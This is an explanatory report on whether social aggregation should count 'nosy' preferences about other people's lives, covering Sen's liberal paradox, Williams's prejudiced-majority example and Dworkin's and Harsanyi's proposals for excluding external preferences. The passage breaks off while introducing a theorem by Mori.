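# Nosy preferences: should aggregation count what people want for other people's lives?

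## What is a nosy preference, and what goes wrong if it is counted?

A nosy preference is a preference about a matter that belongs to someone else's own life. For example, your neighbour may want you not to read a certain book, even though you would read it in private and the neighbour would never have to read it. People have preferences like this about each other's religion, diet, love affairs and home decor. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) imagined a majority "nosey enough" to feel that you must sleep on your back and not on your belly. Anyone who tries to work out what a group wants from what its members want has to decide how to treat such preferences.

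A preference ranks one state of affairs above another, and those states can include facts about other people, such as whether you read a certain book. Utility is a number for how well things go for a person. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) notes that economists generally define it as the satisfaction of the person's preferences. Others use it to mean happiness, and the difference matters here. Aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking or choice for the group.

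This report refers often to two principles of aggregation. The weak Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. Sen proved that this modest-looking principle can conflict with even a very small guarantee of individual liberty. Welfarism is much more demanding. It holds that only the amount of utility each person gets can make one outcome better than another, whatever the source of that utility. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, writes it as a function, W = w(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), in which the goodness of an outcome depends only on the utilities of the n people. Utilitarianism is the special case in which W is the sum of those utilities. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, points out that a rule that ranks outcomes only by the worst-off person's utility is welfarist too. Every version of welfarism treats your neighbour's displeasure at your reading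 the same way as any other effect on utility.

### Where nosiness ends and harm begins

Not every preference about what other people do is nosy. If smoke from your kitchen drifts into the flat next door, the neighbour who wants you to stop has a preference about the neighbour's own lungs. Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), is the classic attempt to draw the line. Under it, society may step in when a person's conduct damages the interests of others. Where an adult's conduct affects nobody else's interests, or "needs not affect them unless they like", the adult should be free to act and take the consequences. Nor may society compel adults for their own good. Mill wanted people to argue with each other about how to live much more than they did, but to use persuasion rather than compulsion.

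Mill knew that almost everything a person does affects someone else, so he asked whether an act caused definite damage or broke an obligation. A man who drinks away the money he owes wrongs his creditors by not paying them. He would have wronged them just as much if he had put the money into a sensible investment and still not paid them.

Offence is a harder case. Suppose the neighbour loses sleep from knowing that the book is on your shelf. The suffering is real, and your reading is one of its causes. Mill would not call it an injury. He saw "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that he holds it, any more than between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it. The comparison works only if your reading belongs to you as the purse belongs to its owner, and the neighbour disputes that.

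A more useful test is whether the complaint would survive if the complainer stopped disapproving. The smoke would still make the neighbour cough, but the sleepless nights would end. The test doesn't settle every case. If you read the book aloud on your balcony, you force people to hear it against their will, and how bad that is for them depends partly on what they think of the text. Mill himself gave distress some weight, at least within a household. He allowed that a man whose habits pain the people he lives with may deserve reproach for it, even when the habits are not vicious.

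Welfarists have a deeper problem than the blurred line between harm and nosiness. The line separates losses of utility by their source, which welfarists have agreed to ignore. Drawing the curtains doesn't necessarily help either. The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare (1976), in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, held that frustrating a person's desire goes against their interest even if they never find out. On that view, your secret reading makes the neighbour worse off even if the neighbour sleeps perfectly well.

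### Four kinds of wish about other people

The neighbour might care about your reading for different reasons. A benevolent neighbour knows you have waited years for this novel and hopes you get to enjoy it. A paternalistic one wants to keep it from you for your own sake, whatever you say, because they think it will frighten you. A moralistic one thinks the book is blasphemous and that nobody should read it, whether or not it harms the reader. A malicious one wants you to go without it because they know you would love it.

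The last three neighbours would all rank "doesn't read" above "reads", so a method of aggregation that uses only rankings cannot distinguish them. Most people, though, would treat them very differently. The paternalist might be right about the book and so deserves a hearing, but hardly a veto. The moralist has made a claim about right and wrong, and it would be odd to settle that claim by counting the people who share it. It is hard to see why the malicious neighbour's preference should be given any weight.

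Counting every nosy preference looks wrong, because a malicious preference then gets the same weight as an equally strong friendly one. Even benevolent preferences cause trouble. Ng describes his own preferences as his own welfare plus some fraction of everyone else's. Suppose that fraction is one tenth, and an illness lowers a patient's welfare by 10 units. If nine friends each care about the patient at that rate, adding up preferences gives a loss of 10 + 9 × 1 = 19, compared with 10 for a friendless patient. A hospital that allocated beds by this sum would put popular patients first. Ng proposes adding up welfare, by which he means happiness, instead of preferences, so that a person's welfare isn't counted again through other people's concern for it.

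Counting none of them also looks wrong. In his critique of utilitarianism in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams considered people who devote themselves to a cause, or who hate cruelty and injustice. He argued that if a utilitarian excluded such projects because describing them involves mentioning other people's happiness or interests, the same criterion would exclude every desire that was not straightforwardly egoistic. A mother's hope that her grown son recovers from his illness is about his life, but a theory that gave it no weight would leave out much of what people want. The son's recovery would still count for his sake, but the fact that it also matters to her would not.

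### The prejudiced majority

Williams also gave the standard example of what happens when nosy preferences are counted. A society contains a small racial minority that does the majority no particular harm. The majority is so prejudiced that it finds the sight of the group, "even the knowledge of its presence", very disagreeable. Attempts to change these feelings would be slow and would probably fail. Someone proposes removing the minority.

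Williams gave no figures, but suppose 10 people in the minority would each lose 100 units of utility if expelled, and each bigot would gain 1 unit from their absence. The minority would lose 1,000 units in total. With 1,000 bigots, the gains would equal the losses, and with 1,001, expulsion would increase total utility. This could happen in a small town, even though each bigot gains only a hundredth of what each victim loses. Ng's switch from preferences to happiness does not solve the problem, since Williams's bigots really do feel uncomfortable and would feel better if the minority were gone.

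Hare's utilitarianism gives equal weight to the equal interests of everyone affected, and it treats ideals, including vile ones, as one more kind of desire. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, the Nazi ought to get his way. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had ever had a desire that intense. He made a similar argument about the sadist who wants to torture someone. The victim's pain will normally exceed the sadist's pleasure, the sadist can often find a substitute or a cure, and letting him go ahead has enormous side effects.

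Hare explained why the example feels like a refutation by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people rely on general principles they learned growing up, which are meant for use under stress and with little information. At the other level, someone with plenty of time and complete knowledge of the facts works out what is best in a particular case. Hare thought that horror at the expulsion comes from the everyday level. It is a good reaction, and a utilitarian parent would teach it. But it developed to deal with cases that people actually meet, so Hare denied that it could be evidence about a far-fetched one.

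This is a decent answer to the lone fanatic. It is a much weaker answer to Williams, because Williams does not need anyone to feel anything with fantastic intensity. He needs a headcount. Chang makes the point in general form: fix the bigot's gain and the victim's loss at any level you like, and some ratio of bigots to victims will be large enough. Write g for each bigot's gain and L for each victim's loss. Expulsion wins whenever

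bigots ÷ victims > L ÷ g.

In the example, the right-hand side is 100. In a country with sixty million bigots and ten victims, it would be enough for each bigot to gain just over one six-millionth of what each victim loses. John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, conceded that the arithmetic works this way and that a large enough ratio of bigots to victims would favour killing the victims.

Hare can still appeal to side effects. Expelling one minority frightens the others and gets officials into bad habits. These harms raise the threshold, but they would remove it only if they kept growing along with the majority, and nothing guarantees that they do.

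Chang has two further complaints. First, Hare has shown that ordinary intuitions might mislead us about strange cases, but not that they mislead us about this one. Perhaps someone thinking at leisure with all the facts would also refuse to count the bigots' relief. Second, many relevant cases aren't strange. Racist preferences bear on segregation and xenophobic ones on immigration law, and where the other considerations are closely balanced, counting the satisfaction of the intolerant could tip the decision. An aggregation rule also lacks the trained conscience that makes a person who follows Hare's advice balk at expelling the neighbours, unless someone builds in an equivalent.

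Giving the bigots' gain less weight raises the number of bigots needed to justify expulsion. If their gain counts for a tenth as much, the threshold rises from more than 1,000 bigots to more than 10,000, and if it counts for a hundredth, to more than 100,000. At any weight above zero, enough bigots would still justify expulsion, so Chang concludes that only leaving such satisfactions out entirely gives an acceptable result.

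### Is adding up the culprit?

A rule that considers only the worst-off person, instead of adding up everyone's preferences, would seem to avoid the problem in Williams's town. Ten exiles at the bottom of the scale would outweigh any number of mildly irritated bigots. The rule has its own drawback, since, as Sen observes, it gives the same result whether it overrides one other person or a billion.

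It does not dispose of the underlying problem, as a comparison of Sen's that Chang recounts makes clear. There are two people. In state x, person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich. In state y, an egalitarian government has moved some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In state z there has been no redistribution. Instead the government lets person 1 torture person 2, and person 1 enjoys it. Sen stipulates that each person has the same utility in z as in y, and that the total is higher in both than in x. Any numbers that fit will do:

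| State | What happens | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Nothing | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| y | Redistribution | 9 | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| z | Torture | 9 | 7 | 16 | 7 |

Someone who adds up utilities must rank y and z equal, and so must someone who looks only at the worst-off. On these numbers, both must also prefer the torture to leaving things as they were. No other function of the utilities can rank y and z differently, because the two utilities are the same in both. To say that y is better than z, one needs information besides the utilities, such as the fact that in z person 1's gain is pleasure in another person's pain.

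A welfarist can protest that real torture would never produce the numbers in Sen's example. Ng thinks that most objections to welfarism confuse basic values with things that matter only because of their effects, and a ban on torture has excellent effects. But Sen stipulates that the effects are equal, to test whether anything else matters. Ng argues that nothing else could. In a world without beings capable of happiness or misery, nothing would matter morally, so whatever matters in our world must matter through its effect on such feelings. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, since it might be that nothing matters without feelings but that, once feelings exist, it matters what they are about.

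In *Equality of What?* Sen quotes John Rawls's complaint that a utilitarian must weigh the pleasure people take in discriminating against one another by its intensity, like any other desire. Rawls thought this pleasure wrong in itself. Sen replies that a person can reject welfarism without going that far, either by disregarding the pleasure or by valuing it even slightly less than an equally intense enjoyment of dinner.

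But a slight discount will not protect the ten people in Williams's town. If the weights in the sum are to protect them, the bigots' relief must have a weight of zero. Harsanyi and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin each proposed giving zero weight to certain classes of preference.

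## Why can liberty conflict with what everyone prefers?

In Williams's town, the bigots win because there are so many of them and their gains are added together. The problem Sen published in 1970 can arise with just two people and one book, without adding up anyone's gains. Both people share the preference that overrides their liberty.

### Three modest conditions

Sen considered rules that combine everyone's rankings of the options into a ranking for the group. He required only that the group's ranking not run in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. In a circle, every option has another above it, so the group has no best option to choose. He proved that no such rule can meet three conditions at once.

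Unrestricted domain means that the rule has to work for any rankings people might have, including spiteful and eccentric ones. The weak Pareto principle requires the group to rank x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options that the group ranks as that person does, whatever anyone else prefers.

Sen illustrated the idea with the colour of your walls. If two states of the world differ only in whether your walls are pink or white, and you prefer pink, the group should rank the pink state higher, even if most of the community would like your walls white. The same goes for whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Liberals usually want everyone to control many such matters, but Sen required only that two people each control one. Protecting just one person would create no contradiction, because a dictatorship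 by that person would meet all three conditions.

The formal condition does not mention privacy. Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, points out that the logic would be the same if you had the right to decide whether the state executed your neighbour without trial, though nobody would call that right liberal. A right is liberal only when the two options differ in something personal to whoever decides.

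### One copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel. Either Lewd reads it, Prude reads it, or no one does. From best to worst, they rank the options as follows:

- **Prude:** no one reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.
- **Lewd:** Prude reads, Lewd reads, no one reads.

Prude would hate reading the book, but hates even more the thought of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would get more pleasure from Prude's discomfort. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wrote that Lewd's "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption".

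The options "Lewd reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what Lewd does with Lewd's own time, so minimal liberalism lets Lewd decide between them. Likewise, Prude decides between "Prude reads" and "no one reads". The two agree on the remaining comparison, between "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads".

| The group must rank | Because | Condition used |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads above no one reads | Lewd prefers it | Minimal liberalism, through Lewd's right |
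| No one reads above Prude reads | Prude prefers it | Minimal liberalism, through Prude's right |
| Prude reads above Lewd reads | Both prefer it | Weak Pareto principle |

Together these make a circle. If the group chooses "Lewd reads", both people would rather have "Prude reads". If it chooses "Prude reads", it makes Prude read a book that Prude has a right not to read. If it chooses "no one reads", it denies Lewd a book that Lewd has a right to read. The designer of the rule can't avoid the circle by excluding these two rankings, because unrestricted domain requires the rule to accept them.

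The Pareto principle and the liberal principle contradict each other only when someone combines what they imply about three pairs of options. They cannot conflict on any single pair, because the Pareto principle applies only when people agree and the liberal principle matters only when they disagree. D. K. Osborne argued from this in 1975 that the two principles could never conflict at all. Chang recounts that Sen called this a plain logical error.

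The general proof works the same way. Suppose person 1 decides between x and y, person 2 decides between z and w, and all four options are different. Let person 1 rank them w, x, y, z and person 2 rank them y, z, w, x. Anyone else may have any ranking that puts w above x and y above z. Then the group must rank x above y by person 1's right, y above z by unanimity, z above w by person 2's right, and w above x by unanimity. This ranking is again a circle. In the Chatterley case, the two pairs have an option in common. If both people had rights over the same pair, a conflict would arise whenever they disagreed about it.

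Measuring how strongly people feel doesn't remove the conflict. A rule that adds up utilities always obeys the weak Pareto principle, because if everyone gets more utility from x than from y, the total for x is higher. So such a rule must override somebody's right in some cases.

### Blau's diagnosis

In *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), Julian Blau explained what is peculiar about Prude and Lewd using only the order in which they rank the options.

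Prude's private matter is the choice between "no one reads" and "Prude reads", which Prude ranks first and second. Lewd's private matter is the choice between "no one reads" and "Lewd reads", which Prude ranks first and last. The gap between first and last includes the gap between first and second, so Prude must care more about whether Lewd reads than about whether Prude does. Lewd likewise cares more about Prude's reading, because Lewd ranks the two options in Lewd's own matter second and third, and the two in Prude's matter first and third. They also disagree about what should happen in each private matter. Blau called preferences like these meddlesome.

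Many nosy preferences are not meddlesome. Suppose Prude wanted no one to read the book, but would rather Lewd read it than have to read it. Prude and Lewd would no longer agree that "Prude reads" beats "Lewd reads", so there would be no circle. The group could respect both rights by letting Lewd read the book.

With two people, the conflict arises only if both are meddlesome, because the general proof requires person 1 to rank x and y between w and z, and person 2 to rank z and w between y and x. Blau therefore proposed that rights should hold unless everyone meddles, in which case the group follows the unanimous preference instead. This removes the contradiction between Prude and Lewd, but it is an odd way to protect liberty, since rights over private life exist to prevent meddling and Blau's rule suspends them when everyone meddles.

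The proposal also fails in larger groups. If we add a bystander who cares mostly about the colour of their own walls, but would mildly prefer that Prude, rather than Lewd, has the book, then not everyone meddles and the rights stay in force. All three people still prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the circle comes back.

One might reply that the group should suspend rights whenever two people meddle, whatever the rest do. But with three people and six options, liberty can conflict with unanimity even though nobody meddles at all:

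| Person | Ranking, best to worst | Decides between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f, a, d, e, b, c | a and b |
| 2 | b, c, f, a, d, e | c and d |
| 3 | d, e, b, c, f, a | e and f |

All three people prefer b to c, d to e, and f to a. Their rights require the group to rank a above b, c above d, and e above f. The group therefore has to rank a above b, b above c, c above d, d above e, e above f, and f above a, which is a cycle. Yet no one counts as meddling by Blau's test. In person 1's ranking, person 1's own pair is in second and fifth place, person 2's pair is in third and sixth, and person 3's pair is in first and fourth, so person 1's own pair doesn't lie entirely between the two members of either other pair. The same is true of the other two people. All three are nosy, since each opposes the choices the others make about their own matters, but none of them clearly cares more about someone else's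 matter than about their own. Blau correctly identified what goes wrong between Prude and Lewd, but meddling in his sense is not the source of the conflict in general.

### Preferences people would rather not have counted

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is not a universal rule, though he didn't dismiss unanimity. But Prude and Lewd agree for incompatible reasons, since Prude wants to keep Lewd away from the book and Lewd wants to make Prude squirm. Chang takes Sen to hold that a society should sometimes refuse a change that everybody prefers, if the change rests on illiberal preferences.

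Sen also noticed that people can have a preference without wanting it to count. Craven explains how the economist Kotaro Suzumura used this idea to avoid the paradox. Suzumura's "liberal individual" asks the group to count only those parts of their preferences that are compatible with what other people want within those people's own protected spheres. If Lewd is liberal in this sense, he would still love to see Prude read the book but accepts that the choice is Prude's. For the group's decision, he therefore ranks "no one reads" above "Prude reads". Since he already ranks "Lewd reads" above "no one reads", he must also rank "Lewd reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd and Prude then no longer both rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle no longer requires the group to do so.

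Even in a large society, one person who defers to every rights-holder is enough to prevent the conflict. That person's ranking already agrees with each rights-holder's preference on the matters that rights-holder is entitled to decide. If they also shared every supposedly unanimous preference in the circle, their own ranking would be circular and therefore inconsistent. They must disagree with at least one of those preferences, so it isn't unanimous.

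The liberal could also be a third person who objects to Prude reading in Lewd's place. Chang notes that this objection is itself a preference about other people's reading, and asks why anyone who counts Prude's and Lewd's preferences about each other should ignore it. Counting this nosy preference can protect liberty, because then not everyone prefers that Prude read instead of Lewd.

But unrestricted domain also allows for a group with no liberals. Somebody outside the group then has to disregard preferences that their owners want counted, and the owners get an outcome that all of them like less. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raised this objection against every theory that gives weight to anything besides people's utility. They argued that any such theory must sometimes require making everyone worse off, and concluded that fairness should have no weight in judging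 policies.

Chang objects to that last step because a theory can contain several principles and rank them. It could follow the Pareto principle whenever everyone agrees and use fairness when people disagree, as they do in nearly all the cases that matter. Kaplow and Shavell have a good objection to imposing a fairness principle that nobody wants, including its intended beneficiary, but they have not shown that fairness is irrelevant to a dispute between a landlord and a tenant.

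Craven went further than Suzumura and stopped treating liberty as part of the rule. On his account, a society is liberal only if enough of its members are. Under majority voting, you control your own reading if at least half of society will back whatever you prefer. Under a dictator, only the dictator's attitude matters. This removes the paradox, and it is a somewhat plausible description of politics, since rights rarely survive once powerful people turn against them. But it is much less helpful to someone designing a rule, because the hated minority in Williams's town needs protection from neighbours who are not liberal.

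### Letting people trade their rights

Allan Gibbard's *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) keeps the Pareto principle but changes the rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes a system in which each person has certain rights over options but can give them up. Prude and Lewd could then make a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to, so both use their freedom to get what they prefer.

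Gibbard gave a more appealing example. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who is happy to do whatever she wants. Edwin would like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina has a right to marry the willing judge rather than stay single, and Edwin has a right to stay single rather than marry Angelina. Both would rather marry each other than have her marry the judge. The rankings are the same as in the Chatterley case, with Edwin in Prude's place and Angelina in Lewd's. Yet if Edwin proposes and Angelina accepts, hardly anyone would think they had lost any liberty.

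Chang defends this solution on liberal grounds. The right to make contracts is a central liberal right, and stopping two adults from making a harmless deal because others disapprove of their motives looks paternalistic. Sen complained that Gibbard's system always overrides rights when they conflict with the Pareto principle. Chang replies that it overrides a right only when the person who holds it cares more about something else. Prude's wish to control Lewd's reading overrides Prude's own wish not to read, but never Lewd's wish to read. Lewd makes a similar sacrifice.

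Sen also doubted that the two would make the deal. He came to agree that people should generally be free to trade such rights, but thought that someone who values minding their own business might refuse the contract even though it would bring about something they desire. For Chang, this refusal means that the person doesn't prefer the deal, all things considered, so the Pareto principle no longer requires it. Sen resisted this because he distinguished what people desire, or what would make them happier, from what they choose. If "preference" means desire, both still prefer that Prude reads, so declining the contract goes against a unanimous preference. The conflict disappears if "preference" means choice, because they don't both choose that outcome. Chang's version of the Pareto principle is more attractive, because it is hard to see why anyone should press a benefit on people who have considered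 it and declined it.

Enforcing the contract is harder. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, since Prude ranks "no one reads" above "Prude reads". Lewd would then get the outcome Lewd ranks last. Lewd therefore has reason to sign only if someone, probably the state, can make Prude read. Having an official check that Prude reads the book would be a worse intrusion into private life than the one Sen started with.

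Chang answers that enforcement problems affect what a society can achieve, but don't settle whether the trade would be good if it could happen. Sen accepted that distinction, but anyone choosing a working rule still has to consider feasibility. Chang also reports Karni's finding that people can manipulate Gibbard's system by cheating. Trading works much better for Edwin and Angelina, who can see whether the wedding takes place, than for Prude and Lewd, because the act promised in their trade is private, and privacy was the reason for having the right.

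### Rights before rankings

Robert Nozick rejected Sen's view that a right determines how a group ranks two options. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people exercise their rights first, and by doing so fix "some features of the world". The group can then use a ranking to choose among the remaining options.

If Prude decides not to read, that removes "Prude reads" from the list, and if Lewd decides to read, that removes "no one reads". Only "Lewd reads" is left, so the group has nothing to decide. There is no circle because the rights aren't built into the group's ranking. This seems closer to how rights work in ordinary life. For example, you choose the color of your own walls directly, without submitting your preference to a procedure that is required to follow it.

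Prude and Lewd end up with an outcome that both like less than "Prude reads". They could accept it, or avoid it by making a contract, which brings back the problem of enforcement. Chang reads Nozick as giving rights priority over the Pareto principle in every case, so his view stays consistent by giving up the principle whenever the two conflict, a consequence Sen had already identified. His view also depends on a prior account of which features of the world each person may decide, and a neighbour who thinks blasphemous books are everybody's business would dispute that account.

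Other definitions of liberty have led to the same conflict. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" idea of freedom, on which a person is free if nobody else has arbitrary power over them. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List (2004) found that a formal version of this idea closely resembles minimal liberalism and is open to a version of Sen's paradox. The philosopher Hun Chung considered rights that depend on how each person understands and describes the options, since people may see the same event differently. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, he proved that these rights can also conflict with the Pareto principle.

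Sen's theorem does not show that nosy preferences are wrong. Edwin's wish that Angelina not marry the judge has the same place in the proof as Prude's wish that Lewd not read, and few people would blame Edwin for it. The theorem depends only on the order in which people rank the options, so it applies equally to preferences that come from love, prudishness or malice. It does show that a rule that always gives effect to unanimous preferences, including nosy ones, must sometimes take away someone's control over their own life. Judging that Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm should count for less than Edwin's wish to marry Angelina requires looking at what each wish is about and where it comes from.

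## Which preferences should be left out, and on what grounds?

The political philosopher Robert Goodin used the term "laundering" for ignoring certain preferences before adding up the rest. As Chang points out, anyone who does this has stopped being a welfarist. The hard part is choosing which preferences to exclude without simply striking out the ones we dislike. Goodin thought the grounds could come from the procedure itself, because our reasons for making decisions by combining people's preferences may also determine which preferences are fit to combine. Dworkin and Harsanyi both argued in this way, but they excluded different sets of preferences.

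### Dworkin's law school

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin considered a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might like the policy because it improves his own chances of getting in. Dworkin called this a personal preference because it concerns one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities. The applicant might also like it because he despises black people. That is an external preference because it concerns the goods and opportunities that other people get.

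An external preference need not be hostile. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people do well but more pleased when white people do, because he identifies with them more easily. If officials counted his preference, it would help white applicants just as contempt for black applicants would.

Dworkin thought only personal preferences should count. This removes most of the case for segregation. White applicants' preferences for getting places themselves still count, but every place the policy gives to a white applicant is one it takes from a black applicant, who presumably wants it just as much.

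Dworkin wanted to leave out external preferences because he thought utilitarianism gets its appeal from treating everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a black applicant's chances depend partly on how much other people respect black people. He called this "double counting".

The label "double counting" is misleading, because nobody's preferences enter the sum twice. A bigot who has no wish to study law has one set of preferences, which the sum includes once. The applicant's fate does enter repeatedly, once for the applicant and again for everyone who has feelings about it, but the dispute is about whether that is unfair. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences was "undercounting", and denied equal respect to the people who hold them. Someone who cares mainly about how others live would lose most of their say, while a selfish neighbour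 would keep all of theirs. Chang thinks the charge of double counting persuades only people who have already decided that these preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase as a summary of his argument.

### Sarah and the Nazi

Dworkin set out that argument more fully in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) and repeated it in a 1985 book. No utilitarian, Dworkin argues, would accept a constitution under which Sarah's preferences count twice as much as anyone else's. But a constitution that counts everyone equally can work in much the same way if a surprising number of people love Sarah and want her preferences to count double. These people are unhappy whenever she gets only an equal share, and if officials count that unhappiness, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would.

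A utilitarian can answer that officials need only notice that Sarah's admirers are disappointed, not agree with them. Dworkin thought this answer inadequate and gave the example of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians satisfy preferences on the ground that nobody is more entitled to satisfaction than anybody else, which the Nazi denies. Utilitarians can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a simple game, because nothing in their theory of justice favours either. But their theory implies that the Nazi is wrong and that officials should try to defeat his preference.

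This is a better argument than the charge of double counting, but it doesn't establish a contradiction. Chang observes that a utilitarian can reject the Nazi's theory, try to talk him out of it, and still think his frustration counts for as long as he believes it. A doctor who thinks a patient's fear of needles is irrational may still take the fear into account. But the utilitarian's position is awkward because it means making some people worse off in their own lives to please believers in a theory the utilitarian thinks is false. The more believers the theory has, the greater the sacrifices others may have to make.

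The argument also excludes the wrong set of preferences. It rules out every political preference based on a rival theory of justice, so it excludes the preferences of Rawls's egalitarian followers along with those of the Nazis. But it doesn't rule out the preference of the man who simply enjoys white people's success more, because he has no theory. Sarah's admirers could also avoid exclusion if they stopped claiming that she deserves double and were just fond of her. To exclude these preferences, Chang relies on the broader principle that an impartial observer who cared equally about everyone might refuse to give weight to an interest that consists in caring about people unequally.

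### Votes that nobody can split

Even if Dworkin's line is in the right place, a ballot doesn't show which side of it a voter's reasons fall on. Someone may vote to ban pornography because they don't want to walk past it, because they despise the people who buy it, or both. Dworkin concluded that a democracy should protect people with rights that rule out in advance the kinds of decision external preferences are likely to drive, such as bans on unpopular speech or on private sexual behaviour.

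In 1981 Dworkin added that better information would not solve the problem, because people can't fully separate their own motives either. He suggested that the law should not seriously harm people to satisfy others' preferences when those preferences are probably mixed with the belief that people like those harmed have bad characters. Pornography would then be legal in private, but a city could restrict shops that sell it to certain districts, provided customers did not have to travel much farther than people shopping for stereos or diamonds.

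Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, objected that external preferences are behind almost every law. Many supporters of a minimum wage, for example, will never earn it and want it because they think it makes the distribution of income fairer, though Dworkin had defended it as a policy that did not depend on external preferences. If so, we can't use the influence of these preferences to identify which laws violate rights. Regan found it more natural to say that the desire to speak is especially important and so deserves extra weight. This seems closer to why people value free speech. However, as Regan acknowledged, enough opposition could outweigh any finite extra weight, so full protection would require giving some preferences absolute priority.

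### Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill

Harsanyi's 1977 proposal excluded less. He left out moral preferences and antisocial ones, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He kept preferences based on affection for family and friends. He called these "personal" preferences, using the word more broadly than Dworkin did.

Harsanyi thought that a utilitarian's reason for satisfying other people's preferences is goodwill towards them. But goodwill towards you can't oblige me to help you hurt somebody else out of spite, so a malicious preference should get no weight, however strong it is. This also answers Hart, at least where malice is concerned, because it excludes only the sadist's malicious preferences and still counts the sadist's wishes for dinner, sleep and medical care as much as anyone's.

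Not every argument for utilitarianism supports this exclusion. In 1953 Harsanyi himself derived utilitarianism from the choice of a self-interested person who doesn't know which member of society they will turn out to be. That person might turn out to be a sadist or a devoted father, so they have a reason to want all preferences counted. Chang accepts that leaving out external preferences conflicts with this version of utilitarianism and prefers to start from an observer with equal concern for everybody, so the case for the exclusion depends on how convincing that starting point is.

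The label "antisocial" can also be hard to apply. A tenant whose landlord cheated her may resent him and want him to suffer. Harsanyi lists resentment as antisocial, but hers seems quite different from a sadist's pleasure.

By 1988 Harsanyi had decided to exclude all external preferences, including affectionate ones. Goodwill alone doesn't justify this change, since goodwill towards a mother is a good reason to care about what she wants for her son. Excluding her preferences for him requires the argument from equality, that people shouldn't get more because more people love them.

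### Love and conscience

On Dworkin's view, a mother's wish to spend the night beside her sick son's bed counts, because it is about how she spends her own time, but her wish that he recover doesn't. Her grief if he dies is harder to classify. Chang notes that Dworkin never said what a "good" is, and that if satisfying an external preference can be a good, every external preference is also a personal one. If we count the mother's grief because it is her own painful experience, we seem to have to count the discomfort of Williams's bigots for the same reason. Dworkin's distinction gives no obvious way to count one and not the other. Harsanyi's earlier view does, because grief comes from love and the bigots' discomfort comes from ill will. This is a serious advantage of his narrower filter, though it still favours popular patients over friendless ones.

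Dworkin's filter also removes some preferences about a person's own conduct. An ascetic may want to consume less so that other people can have more. Dworkin thought this preference "parasitic" on a moral or political theory and refused to count it. Chang applies the same reasoning to people who recycle out of conviction. Suppose that sorting rubbish takes a recycler 2 units of effort each week and gives her 3 units of satisfaction. If a planner ignores the satisfaction, she seems to lose 2 units a week, and the planner has a reason to stop the recycling. Kaplow and Shavell gave the example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone, but does so because she enjoys pleasing the audience. A planner who ignored that enjoyment would conclude that she shouldn't perform.

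Chang would count people's moral views about how to live their own lives and ignore their moral views about how others should live. The ascetic can then go without, and the singer can sing. Someone who objects to pornography on moral grounds can ask not to see it on a billboard, but can't ask for a neighbour to be stopped from owning it. This rule fits the idea of a nosy preference better than Dworkin's does, since the ascetic isn't interfering with anybody.

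### Prude and Lewd in numbers

Putting numbers on the Chatterley case shows how much the result depends on the choice of filter. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit from reading the book and 2 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd gains 1 unit from reading it and 2 if Prude does. These numbers match the rankings Sen gave Prude and Lewd.

| What counts | Prude reads | No one reads | Lewd reads | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
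| Everything | −1 + 2 = +1 | 0 | −2 + 1 = −1 | Prude reads |
| Everything except Lewd's delight at Prude's reading | −1 | 0 | −2 + 1 = −1 | No one reads |
| Everything except Prude's distress at Lewd's reading | −1 + 2 = +1 | 0 | +1 | Tie between Prude and Lewd |
| Only feelings about one's own reading | −1 | 0 | +1 | Lewd reads |

If Lewd's delight is malice, Harsanyi's 1977 filter removes it, and whether Lewd gets to read depends on why Prude is distressed. If the distress is simple distaste, the filter keeps it. No one reads, and Lewd loses a harmless pleasure because Prude dislikes the thought of it. If the distress is a moral judgement, the filter removes it too, and Lewd gets to read.

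Only the filter in the last row protects both people's rights regardless of the size of the numbers. As long as Prude would rather not read and Lewd would rather read, Lewd gets the book. But both still prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the filter violates the weak Pareto principle, as Sen's theorem implies it must.

### Mori's theorem

The economist John Mori derived the same filter without judging anyone's motives. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026), Mori proved that a society that always defers to people about their own outcomes must rank everything by their self-regarding preferences.

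In the model, a social outcome is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that gives one outcome for each person, such as what that person reads. People and society also rank lotteries over these lists, and they do so by expected utility. Mori makes two further assumptions:

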